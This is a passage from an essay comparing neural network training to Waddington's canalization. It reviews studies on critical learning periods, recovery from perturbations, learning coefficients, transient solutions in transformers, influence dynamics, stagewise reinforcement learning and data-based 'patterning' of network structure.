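An experimenter can also disturb the data. In *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017) imitated childhood cataracts by training an image classifier on blurred photographs, then on clear ones for 160 epochs (passes through the data). If the blur lasted beyond the first 40 to 60 epochs, the network never fully recovered, and its final error was up to three times that of a network trained without blur. A 40-epoch blur did the most harm when it began at about epoch 30, while the network was still improving rapidly, and little harm when it began later.

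These results resemble the sensitive periods of heat-shocked fly pupae, and Achille and colleagues compare them in detail with experiments on kittens' eyesight. The harm did not depend on the size of the disturbance. Training on upside-down images or with shuffled labels left no lasting damage. Replacing the images with pure noise did less harm than blurring them, apparently because the network learns from blurred images that fine detail does not exist, but learns nothing about images from noise. Such periods do not require specially evolved machinery, since *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* (2023) reports them in networks that only multiply matrices, where they depend on the number of layers and the structure of the data.

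Pawlak (2025), in *On the Occurence of Critical Learning Periods in Neural Networks*, reproduced the damage and then largely repaired it. The learning rate in these experiments shrank by 3 per cent every epoch, so after 140 epochs of blurred images it was only about a seventieth of its starting value. Resetting the rate when clear images replaced the blurred ones almost closed the gap in accuracy. Achille and colleagues also found a critical period with a constant rate, so the shrinking rate cannot be the whole explanation. Pawlak suggests that a low constant rate can trap a network too. Whether a network recovers therefore depends on its later training, and a claim about the limits of recovery has to specify the learning rate.

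Average accuracy can miss some of the remaining damage. When Pawlak corrupted the images of only some classes early in training, the finished network confused those classes with the clean ones in both directions, even when its overall accuracy was high. Resetting the learning rate helped less in this case.

### Is there a limit to recovery?

If training has valley walls, networks should recover from disturbances up to a certain size but not from larger ones. *It's Much Easier for Neural Networks to learn Game of Life Dynamics* (2026) describes such an experiment with networks that learn the Game of Life, in which fixed rules switch the cells of a grid on and off. The researchers took networks that had succeeded, flipped the signs of up to eight parameters or added random noise, and trained them again.

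Every type of network succeeded less often after some disturbances. One type, whose activation functions are adjustable polynomials, retrained much less reliably once the noise reached 0.75 on a scale that went up to 1. Flipping more signs did not clearly have a larger effect on this type, and the samples were small. These results are some evidence for a limit, but success meant only that the network could do the task again, possibly with a different solution.

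A temporary change in the training method can also have lasting effects. *The Viscosity of Logic* (2026) studied preference tuning, in which a language model learns to favour the answers that people prefer. A setting called β controls how close the model stays to its original version. One group of models trained for 200 steps with β at 0.01. Another trained for 200 steps at 0.02 and then 200 more at 0.01. The second group finished with worse capabilities in all five seeds. The researchers conclude that the earlier setting did damage that the later one could not reverse. However, the second group also trained for twice as long, which could explain the loss by itself. A third group with 400 steps at 0.01 would separate the two explanations.

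### Do similar networks hide their differences?

Rutherford and Lindquist revealed hidden variation in flies by weakening one protein. None of the experiments on seeds or split runs does the equivalent for networks, though networks also have hidden variation. PolyPythias models with similar accuracy disagree on many individual questions, and copies of ResNet-20 with similar accuracy have different internal representations. A direct test would give networks that perform alike increasingly unusual inputs and measure whether their results diverge.

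Such a test would have to allow for the threshold effect that complicated Waddington's crossvein experiment. Suppose each network has an underlying skill s, and its accuracy is the S-shaped function 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). Networks with skills of 4 and 3 score 98.2 and 95.3 per cent, a gap of less than 3 points. If a stress lowers both skills by 3.5, they score 62.2 and 37.8 per cent, a gap of more than 24. The gap widens even though the difference in skill is unchanged and neither network had a buffer that could fail. Comparing the probabilities that the networks assign to the right answers would partly avoid this problem. The test should also check that the same networks do worst each time researchers apply the same kind of stress, because otherwise the spread could be noise.

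### Does a lower learning coefficient mean better recovery?

Degeneracy seems a natural explanation for robustness. Urdshals and colleagues, who found that Pythia checkpoints with lower LLCs tolerate coarser rounding, also derived a formula for the effect. If a network has d parameters and an LLC of λ, the number of bits needed for each parameter is roughly

b ≈ (λ/d) log₂(1/ε)

where ε is the rise in loss that the experimenter will tolerate. The argument compares volumes and does not guarantee the result for any particular network. As with rounding, checkpoints with higher LLCs coped less well when the researchers replaced tables of weights with products of smaller tables.

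These experiments measured the loss immediately after the change, with no further training, so they are evidence about tolerance. Tolerance can hinder recovery. Suppose the change moves a single parameter w from 0 to 0.1. If the loss is w², it rises to 0.01. If the loss is w⁴, which has half the LLC, it rises to only 0.0001, so the more degenerate network tolerates the change far better. But under gradient descent with very small steps, w falls back to 0.01 in about 1.15 units of time for w² and about 1,240 for w⁴. In a perfectly flat direction, w never returns because the slope is zero.

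Singular learning theory therefore gives no general reason to expect homeorhesis in the parameters. It does suggest that pushes along flat directions will leave predictions on ordinary data almost unchanged. This could explain how two copies of a network can drift apart with no barrier between them, although Kwok and colleagues did not measure the LLC.

No one has shown that a lower LLC predicts better recovery. Comparing checkpoints from one run would be a poor test. The LLC mostly rises as language models train, and resistance to pushes rises as image classifiers train. If both happened in one network, a higher LLC would appear to increase resistance. A fairer test would compare networks at the same step and with the same loss but different LLCs, give each the same push, and track each network alongside an undisturbed copy.

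### Is there anything like evolved buffering?

Waddington credited canalization to natural selection, and researchers disagree about which part of machine learning resembles evolution. *Nothing makes sense in deep learning, except in the light of evolution* (2022) treats a network's weights as its developing body and training as the body's adaptation during life, so the closest counterpart to evolution is the engineers' choice of designs. In *The Genomic Code* (2024), Mitchell and Cheney instead compare evolution to the learning algorithm. In their account, evolution sets the strengths of the interactions between genes, which shape Waddington's landscape, and development uses these interactions to build an animal.

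What canalization would mean depends on whether training is compared to development or to evolution. If training is like development, the test is whether a disturbed run rejoins its path. If training is like evolution, a trained network is like a genome, and the test is whether its output stays the same when its weights are altered. The rounding experiments measure this second kind of robustness, and their results favour canalization much more than those of the split runs.

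*Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026) includes both levels. A small network acts as the genome and generates the connection weights of a larger one. The researchers altered these weights at random and compared the results with directly trained networks. When the larger network's modules had fewer than 60 units, the generated weights were significantly more robust to the changes. Bigger modules were robust with either method, presumably because they contain more redundancy. An indirect, genome-like encoding can therefore provide some buffering, although this experiment also measured accuracy without any retraining.

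Engineers might produce buffering unintentionally by dropping designs that train unreliably, as Siegal and Bergman's simulation did by discarding unstable gene networks. Some common choices do make training less sensitive to small perturbations. Kwok and colleagues found that perturbations had less effect when the learning rate rose more gradually at the start of training, when batches were larger, and when networks were wide and shallow. Combining the gradual rise with a wide, shallow network reduced the effect further but did not eliminate sensitivity at the start of training.

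It is not known whether selection produced any of this stability. An automated search could test this by selecting network designs over many generations for final accuracy alone. If later designs also recovered better from pushes partway through training, the buffering would be a by-product of selection, as in the simulated genes. If they recovered no better, selecting for accuracy would not be enough to produce buffering.

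## Can the theory predict or steer a change before it happens?

The landscapes fitted to stem cells earned some trust by predicting the results of experiments before anyone ran them. An equivalent test for a neural network would be to predict which structures form during training, or to change the training data to produce a chosen structure. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues argue that researchers should learn to do both. In their account, the data shape the loss landscape, the landscape guides training, and training builds the internal structure that determines how a network handles unfamiliar inputs. They point out that developers already change the data when they fine-tune a model on selected examples or human preferences, but understand little about the steps that follow.

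Four papers test parts of the chain. All have authors at Timaeus, the research organisation where Hoogland works, so they are not independent checks on one another. Their networks are also small, and the largest language model has 14 million parameters.

### A general solution that appears first and then fades

In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) trained two-layer transformers with 2.65 million parameters on a variant of the regression problem described earlier. Each sequence held 16 examples generated from one set of eight hidden weights, called a task. They drew the tasks from a fixed set of size M and trained separate networks with M ranging from 1 to 32,768. They trained one more network with a new task for every sequence.

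A network can solve this problem in two ways. The specialised method is to memorise the M tasks, check how well each one fits the examples so far, and average them, with the best-fitting tasks counting most. The general method, ridge regression, is to estimate the weights from the examples alone, shrinking them slightly towards zero.

Suppose each task is a single weight, the set of training tasks contains the weights 1 and 3, and the first example has an input of 1 and an output of 1.5. At the experiment's noise level, the specialised method estimates the weight at 1.001, because a weight of 3 fits the example much worse. Ridge regression estimates it at 1.33. The specialised method is the most accurate possible on the training tasks for any finite M, but ridge regression also works on tasks the network has never seen.

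Networks trained on up to 128 tasks ended close to the specialised method, those trained on 362 or more ended close to ridge regression, and those trained on 182 or 256 ended in between. For networks trained on 16 to 128 tasks, the error on new tasks first fell towards that of ridge regression and then rose again, as the networks approached this general solution and then moved away from it.

Carroll and colleagues explain this with the free energy trade-off. At intermediate M, they expect the specialised solution to have a lower loss but a higher LLC, so a Bayesian learner would prefer ridge regression until the number of samples n satisfies

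n / ln n = (difference in LLC) / (difference in loss)

As M grows, the loss difference should shrink and the LLC difference should grow, which delays the switch. In the earlier example of a Bayesian switch, the LLC difference was 15, the loss difference was 0.05, and the switch came at about 2,300 samples. Doubling the LLC difference and halving the loss difference moves the switch to about 11,200 samples. At low M, the specialised solution should have both lower loss and lower LLC, so the network should go straight to it. At very high M, the switch should come too late to see.

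Panwar and colleagues reported the phenomenon in 2024, before this explanation was proposed. It still had to be tested whether the losses and LLCs change with M as the explanation requires. The loss was very likely to, because the specialised method turns into ridge regression as M grows. The LLC was the real test, because finding that specialised networks stayed simpler than the ridge network at values of M where the detour occurs would have cast serious doubt on the explanation.

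The results mostly supported the theory. The LLC of the specialised networks rose with M and passed that of the ridge network at about the value of M where the detours began. But it stopped rising above M = 32, which Carroll and colleagues had not expected. They suspect that these networks only approximate the specialised method. They could also measure the LLC only in fully trained networks, so the value for ridge regression comes from networks trained on many tasks, not from a network that came close to ridge regression during training and then moved away.

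The networks that never left ridge regression are a bigger problem for the theory, because a Bayesian learner must eventually abandon the general solution, however large M is. Carroll and colleagues suggest that these networks may have been too small, trained too briefly or no longer able to change much, or that gradient descent may differ from Bayesian learning here. Their preliminary analysis did not settle the question.

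A more ordinary account also predicts the detour. Every training sequence trains the network on ridge regression, but only one in M trains it on any particular task. Gradient descent should therefore learn the general method first and take longer to memorise the tasks when there are more of them. Only the free energy account ties the time of the switch to the LLCs, so an experimenter could separate the two accounts by keeping M fixed and varying the network's design. This would change the LLCs without changing how often each task appears.

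Neither account uses Waddington's picture. The paths bend towards one solution and then continue to another, with no fork where similar networks separate. The study does improve on the earlier search for "forms". Carroll and colleagues again used principal component analysis to plot the networks' behaviour, this time for all the networks together, but they knew in advance what the two ideal methods would output. They could therefore mark both methods on the plot without using them to construct it, and the second component still separated the two. The two plotted components together accounted for only 27.5 per cent of the variance.

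### Training examples whose effect changes sign

Standard methods for tracing a network's behaviour to its training data give each example a fixed influence on every other. In *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025) used singular learning theory to predict that this influence should change during training, sometimes from helpful to harmful, and that it may peak when the network moves from one solution to another.

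They measure influence in nearly the same way as a susceptibility, but with the loss on a second example in place of the disturbance to a head. The influence of example i on example j is

influence = −Cov(ℓᵢ, ℓⱼ)

where ℓᵢ and ℓⱼ are the losses on the two examples as the sampler wanders around a checkpoint. A negative value means that giving i more weight in training would lower the loss on j.

The forecast follows from a standard identity. Suppose the posterior has probability p in one region and 1 − p in another, and the average losses on the two examples differ between the regions by Δᵢ and Δⱼ. Then

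Cov(ℓᵢ, ℓⱼ) = (average covariance within the regions) + p(1 − p)ΔᵢΔⱼ

The last term is largest when p = ½ and vanishes when one region has all the probability. If moving to the new region lowers one example's loss by 0.4 and raises another's by the same amount, the term is −0.04 at the midpoint and −0.014 when p is 0.9. If the pair's ordinary covariance is 0.01, the two examples would therefore switch from helping to hindering each other during the transition, and then switch back. In a classical model, the posterior narrows around a single solution, so this term never appears.

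Lee and colleagues first tested the forecast on a two-layer linear network that learned 15 features of eight living things. The network learned to separate animals from plants first, then mammals from birds, then dogs from cats. Examples of dogs helped it learn about sparrows while it was separating animals from plants, but hindered it while it was separating mammals from birds. Retraining the network without the dog gave a similar pattern. The plot somewhat overstates this agreement, because its curve uses the sampler settings that best matched the retraining results.

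A second experiment is more convincing because it used the influence curves to forecast when an intervention would matter. The researchers removed the dog for only 100 passes through the data, starting at different times. The curve for the cat implied that removal would help most at about pass 6,000 and do most harm at about pass 3,000, and both predictions were correct. The critical time for the sparrow came earlier. The forecast would have failed if the effect had been the same at all times or had peaked at a different time.

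This result can be derived without singular learning theory. Lee and colleagues also derived the influence curves from the exact equations for linear networks, which involve no posterior or competing regions, and found the same peaks and sign changes. The S-shaped curves described earlier show why timing matters. A brief interruption delays the learning of a pattern, and a given delay changes the loss most when the curve is steepest.

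The language model results are harder to explain this way. Lee and colleagues measured influence between kinds of token in Pythia-14M. Opening and closing brackets helped each other very early in training but soon began to hinder each other. Influence between tokens in repeated sequences began to grow at about step 128 and peaked at about step 30,000, roughly when earlier work had found the induction circuit at its strongest.

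They then trained their own copy of the model, saving a checkpoint every 100 steps, and tested it on random sequences whose second half repeated the first. Influence between the repeated halves of different sequences rose sharply as the induction circuit formed, while influence involving the unrepeated halves did not. But the attention scores of the future induction heads began to rise slightly earlier, so the influence measurement gave no better warning of the change than a score researchers had designed for these heads.

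In a further experiment, the researchers gave repeated sequences extra weight at different times. This sped up the circuit's formation much more when the circuit was beginning to form than it did earlier. In the simplest model of an S-shaped learning curve, doubling a pattern's weight doubles the speed at which the network learns it, so a fixed period of double weight saves the same amount of time whenever it comes, provided the pattern is not yet learned. The experiment therefore counts against treating induction as a single independent pattern. An ordinary account could still explain the result, because second-layer induction heads depend on previous-token heads in the first layer, and practice at the whole task may do little good until those first-layer heads exist.

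Waddington's landscape includes something similar, the limited window in which a cell can respond to an inducing signal. But Lee and colleagues did not derive their forecast from embryology, and they could not have learned from embryology which tokens to weight or when.

### Agents that learn from reward

In reinforcement learning, an agent takes actions, receives rewards and gradually changes its behaviour to receive more. Its rule for choosing actions is its policy. Its regret is the amount by which the policy's average reward falls short of the best possible. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, extended Watanabe's theory to this setting by putting regret in the place of loss and complete episodes in the place of data samples. They proved that the free energy of a region is then

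F = nGₙ + λ ln n + smaller terms

where Gₙ is the regret estimated from n episodes and λ is the LLC of the regret.

An agent's data come from its own earlier policies, so to judge a new policy from old episodes, Elliott and colleagues weight each episode by how much more or less likely the new policy would have been to take the same actions. The theorem also requires that no episode's reward exceed the best average reward from its starting position. This rules out many games of chance. If a coin toss gives a reward of 1 or 0, the best average is 0.5, and an episode with a reward of 1 exceeds it. The condition holds when actions have deterministic results and the network can represent an optimal policy. A learner would pause at policies that are good locally but not the best overall, and for these the theorem needs a further condition that researchers have to check case by case.

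Before describing the experiments, the paper predicts that training should move between plateaus through sudden drops in regret, and that the LLC should rise at each drop. The second prediction is more informative because other researchers had already seen plateaus in reinforcement learning. An LLC that stayed level or fell as regret dropped would have refuted it.

The test used a simulated mouse looking for cheese on a grid of 121 open cells. The cheese was placed at random in a share α of episodes and in the top-left corner in the rest, and α varied between training conditions. Each extra step the mouse took multiplied the reward by γ. There are only 14,520 possible combinations of mouse and cheese positions, so the researchers could calculate the regret exactly. They estimated the LLC in 25 runs with α = 0.6 and γ = 0.98, which typically passed through three policies.

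| Policy | Behaviour | Mean LLC | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Moves up or left at random, wherever the cheese is | 28 | 6 |
| Second | Heads for the corner, through the cheese if it is on the way | 126 | 47 |
| Third | Takes a shortest path to the cheese | 329 | 85 |

The LLC rose rapidly at both transitions, so the second forecast held. Within the third phase, the LLC fell slowly in every run while the regret hardly changed. This is consistent with the formula, which favours the simpler of two solutions with equal regret.

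The result is not very surprising. The first policy doesn't depend on where the mouse and the cheese are, the second uses some of that information, and the third uses all of it. Most reasonable measures of complexity would put them in that order, and gradient descent might well find a fixed preference for two directions before a rule that depends on the whole grid. Elliott and colleagues also chose these values of α and γ because they gave the most runs with two clear transitions. With γ at 0.99 and α at 0.6 or 0.7, the agents skipped the second policy.

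The theory could make a stronger forecast about those skips. A Bayesian learner passes through the second policy only if the switch into it comes before the switch out of it. With the LLCs in the table, this requires the second drop in regret to be less than about 2.1 times the first. Raising α makes the corner a worse place to go, which should enlarge the second drop, and the skips did occur at higher α. Regret can be calculated exactly, so researchers could check the threshold for each setting, using LLCs estimated at that setting.

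Elliott and colleagues did find a formula for when the second policy appears, but it does not come from the theory. They fitted the number of training steps to the settings and obtained

steps ≈ −180 + 688α + 15.1/(1 − γ)

For α = 0.6 and γ = 0.98, this gives about 990 steps. The fit is close, with errors of at most 9 per cent, but those errors are measured on the same runs used to fit it, and it doesn't use the LLC. The sign of the α term is also surprising, because the researchers had reasoned that a higher α would give the agent more incentive to leave the first policy, yet the second policy appeared later at higher α.

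The experiment is a small example of what worries Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues about alignment. If the designers had wanted a mouse that finds cheese and had stopped the main example run at step 2,000, they would have got one that goes to the corner, even though finding the cheese was the best policy under the reward.

### Working backwards from structure to data

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues described interpretability as learning to read a network's structure, and proposed a counterpart, "patterning", as learning to write it. They had no method for patterning, but Wang and Murfet supplied one a year later by running the susceptibility calculation in reverse.

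Susceptibilities state how each measurement of a network's structure would respond to a small change in the data. If the vector dh lists the changes in weight for each kind of data, and dμ lists the resulting changes in the measurements, then

dμ = χ dh

where χ is the table of susceptibilities, with a row for each measurement and a column for each kind of data. To find data that would produce a wanted change, Wang and Murfet solve for dh:

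dh = χ⁺ dμ

Here χ⁺ is the pseudoinverse of the table. When many changes to the data would have the desired effect, it gives the smallest one.

Suppose there are two heads and three kinds of text. The first head responds with strength 1 to the first and third kinds, and the second head responds with strength 2 to the second kind only. To raise the first head's measurement by 1 and leave the other alone, an experimenter could add one unit of the first kind of text. The pseudoinverse solution is to add half a unit each of the first and third kinds. This has the same effect, but the size of the change, measured as the length of dh, is 0.71 instead of 1. If a structure responds only weakly to every kind of data, steering it requires very large changes, and if it does not respond at all, no change of data will work.

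The first test used the two-layer language model design from the earlier sections, with about 3 million parameters. In that model, the second principal component of the susceptibilities contrasts the induction circuit with the other heads, so the calculation reduces to weighting each token according to its score on that component. Wang and Murfet measured the scores in the fully trained model and then trained new models from scratch. They multiplied the weight of the tokens most strongly tied to induction by 0, 1, 2 or 4, with four seeds for each multiplier.

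They forecast that less weight would delay or prevent the circuit and more weight would speed it up, and both forecasts were correct. Induction heads almost entirely failed to form with a weight of 0, and formed earlier and more strongly with a weight of 4. Many models with a weight of 4 had three induction heads, while models with normal weights usually had one. As side effects, all the altered models predicted ordinary text somewhat less well, and removing the induction tokens changed how the heads responded to numbers and parts of words.

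The forecast would have failed if the circuit had formed on schedule regardless of the weights. But few people would have expected that, since a network is unlikely to learn to continue repeated sequences if it isn't trained to do so. A harder test would compare these weights with weights from a simple rule, such as picking out any pair of tokens that had already occurred in the text. If the simple rule worked as well, the calculation would have added nothing for this circuit. The method also needed a finished model that already had the circuit, so it steered a repeat of a known development.

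Wang and Murfet's bracket experiment did start from an embryological picture, the "rainbow serpent" plots of the network's "body plan". The plots showed that the spacing fin arranges spaces by how many spaces precede them, so Wang and Murfet guessed that long runs of another character would produce another fin. They replaced half the closing curly brackets in the training text with runs of 1 to 50 brackets, and a new fin appeared, ordered in the same way. They chose this change by hand, without the pseudoinverse, and their prediction didn't use Waddington's valleys or the free energy formula.

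### Choosing between two rules

Wang and Murfet's second main test is the strongest result in the four papers because its answer is harder to guess from common sense. They used a task from Li and colleagues in which a small transformer decides whether a string of round brackets is correctly nested. The training data leave out strings that have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets in a wrong order, such as "))((". A network can therefore get every training example right either by checking the nesting or by just counting brackets. A network that checks nesting rejects the omitted strings, while one that counts accepts them, so testing a network on these strings shows which rule it has learned.

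Both rules have zero loss on the training data, so according to the free energy formula the posterior should give more weight to the one with the lower LLC. To steer training towards one rule, an experimenter should add examples that raise the LLC of the other. Wang and Murfet measured the susceptibility of 1,024 training examples in three networks that checked nesting and three that counted, and looked for the largest differences.

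Two kinds of example stood out. "Almost nested" strings are correct except for two extra closing brackets at the end. The measurements implied that adding these would raise the LLC of nesting and so favour counting. "Almost equal" strings have two more brackets of one kind than the other, and for much of the string the closing brackets so far usually outnumber the opening ones. The measurements implied that adding these would raise the LLC of counting and so favour nesting. Both rules reject all of these strings, so adding them gives the network no evidence about which rule is right.

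The researchers made two new datasets by replacing some of the original incorrect strings with strings of one kind or the other, and trained 100 networks on each of the three datasets.

| Training data | Expected effect on the LLC | Measured effect on the LLC | Mean accuracy on the omitted strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | None | None | 0.310 |
| More "almost nested" strings | Higher for nesting | Higher for nesting, almost unchanged for counting | 0.004 |
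| More "almost equal" strings | Higher for counting | Lower for both, especially nesting | 0.497 |

With the first new dataset, all 100 networks learned to count. The calculation had correctly implied that near misses would shift the mix of rules towards counting, although someone who thinks of training examples as lessons might have expected them to teach the nesting rule. The theory would have failed here if the mix had stayed the same or moved towards nesting.

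The second dataset was meant to move networks towards nesting by making counting more complex. It did move them towards nesting, but by making nesting simpler. Wang and Murfet suggest that the change of data was too large for a calculation that assumes very small changes. That is plausible, since they had replaced about a third of the training set. Because a correct forecast about behaviour can rest on a wrong one about the geometry, researchers have to measure both.

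The results on the original dataset conflict with a literal reading of the theory. With 200,000 examples, a difference of 1 in the LLC gives odds of 200,000 to 1, ignoring smaller terms, so nearly every network should learn the same rule unless the two are almost exactly tied. But some networks learned to count and others to check nesting, depending on their seed and the order of their data. The LLC appears to shift the proportion of networks that learn each rule, consistent with the theory, but the starting point and the path of gradient descent still matter.

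The method also takes a lot of computation. Measuring enough susceptibilities for the induction experiment took about 500 times as much as training the model once. Wang and Murfet expect this ratio to fall for larger models, because the computation needed to train a model grows faster with its size than the computation needed to measure one checkpoint. They also suggest training a second network to estimate the susceptibilities.

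In their discussion of related work, Wang and Murfet compare patterning to morphogens, the chemical signals that guide cells in an embryo, and cite Waddington alongside the idea that a small change at the right time can redirect a cell. Their experiments did not test that idea, because they used the altered data throughout training. Wang and Murfet hope eventually to adjust the data during training, and suspect that a brief change may be enough, after which training on ordinary data would complete the structure.

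The bracket task would be a good place to try this. An experimenter could train networks briefly on the "almost equal" dataset, switch to the original data, and vary the timing of the switch. Both rules fit the original data perfectly, so training on it would put little pressure on a network that has already learned the nesting rule to change. If the "almost equal" data had lasting effects only between two points in training, that interval would resemble the window in which a cell can still change its fate.
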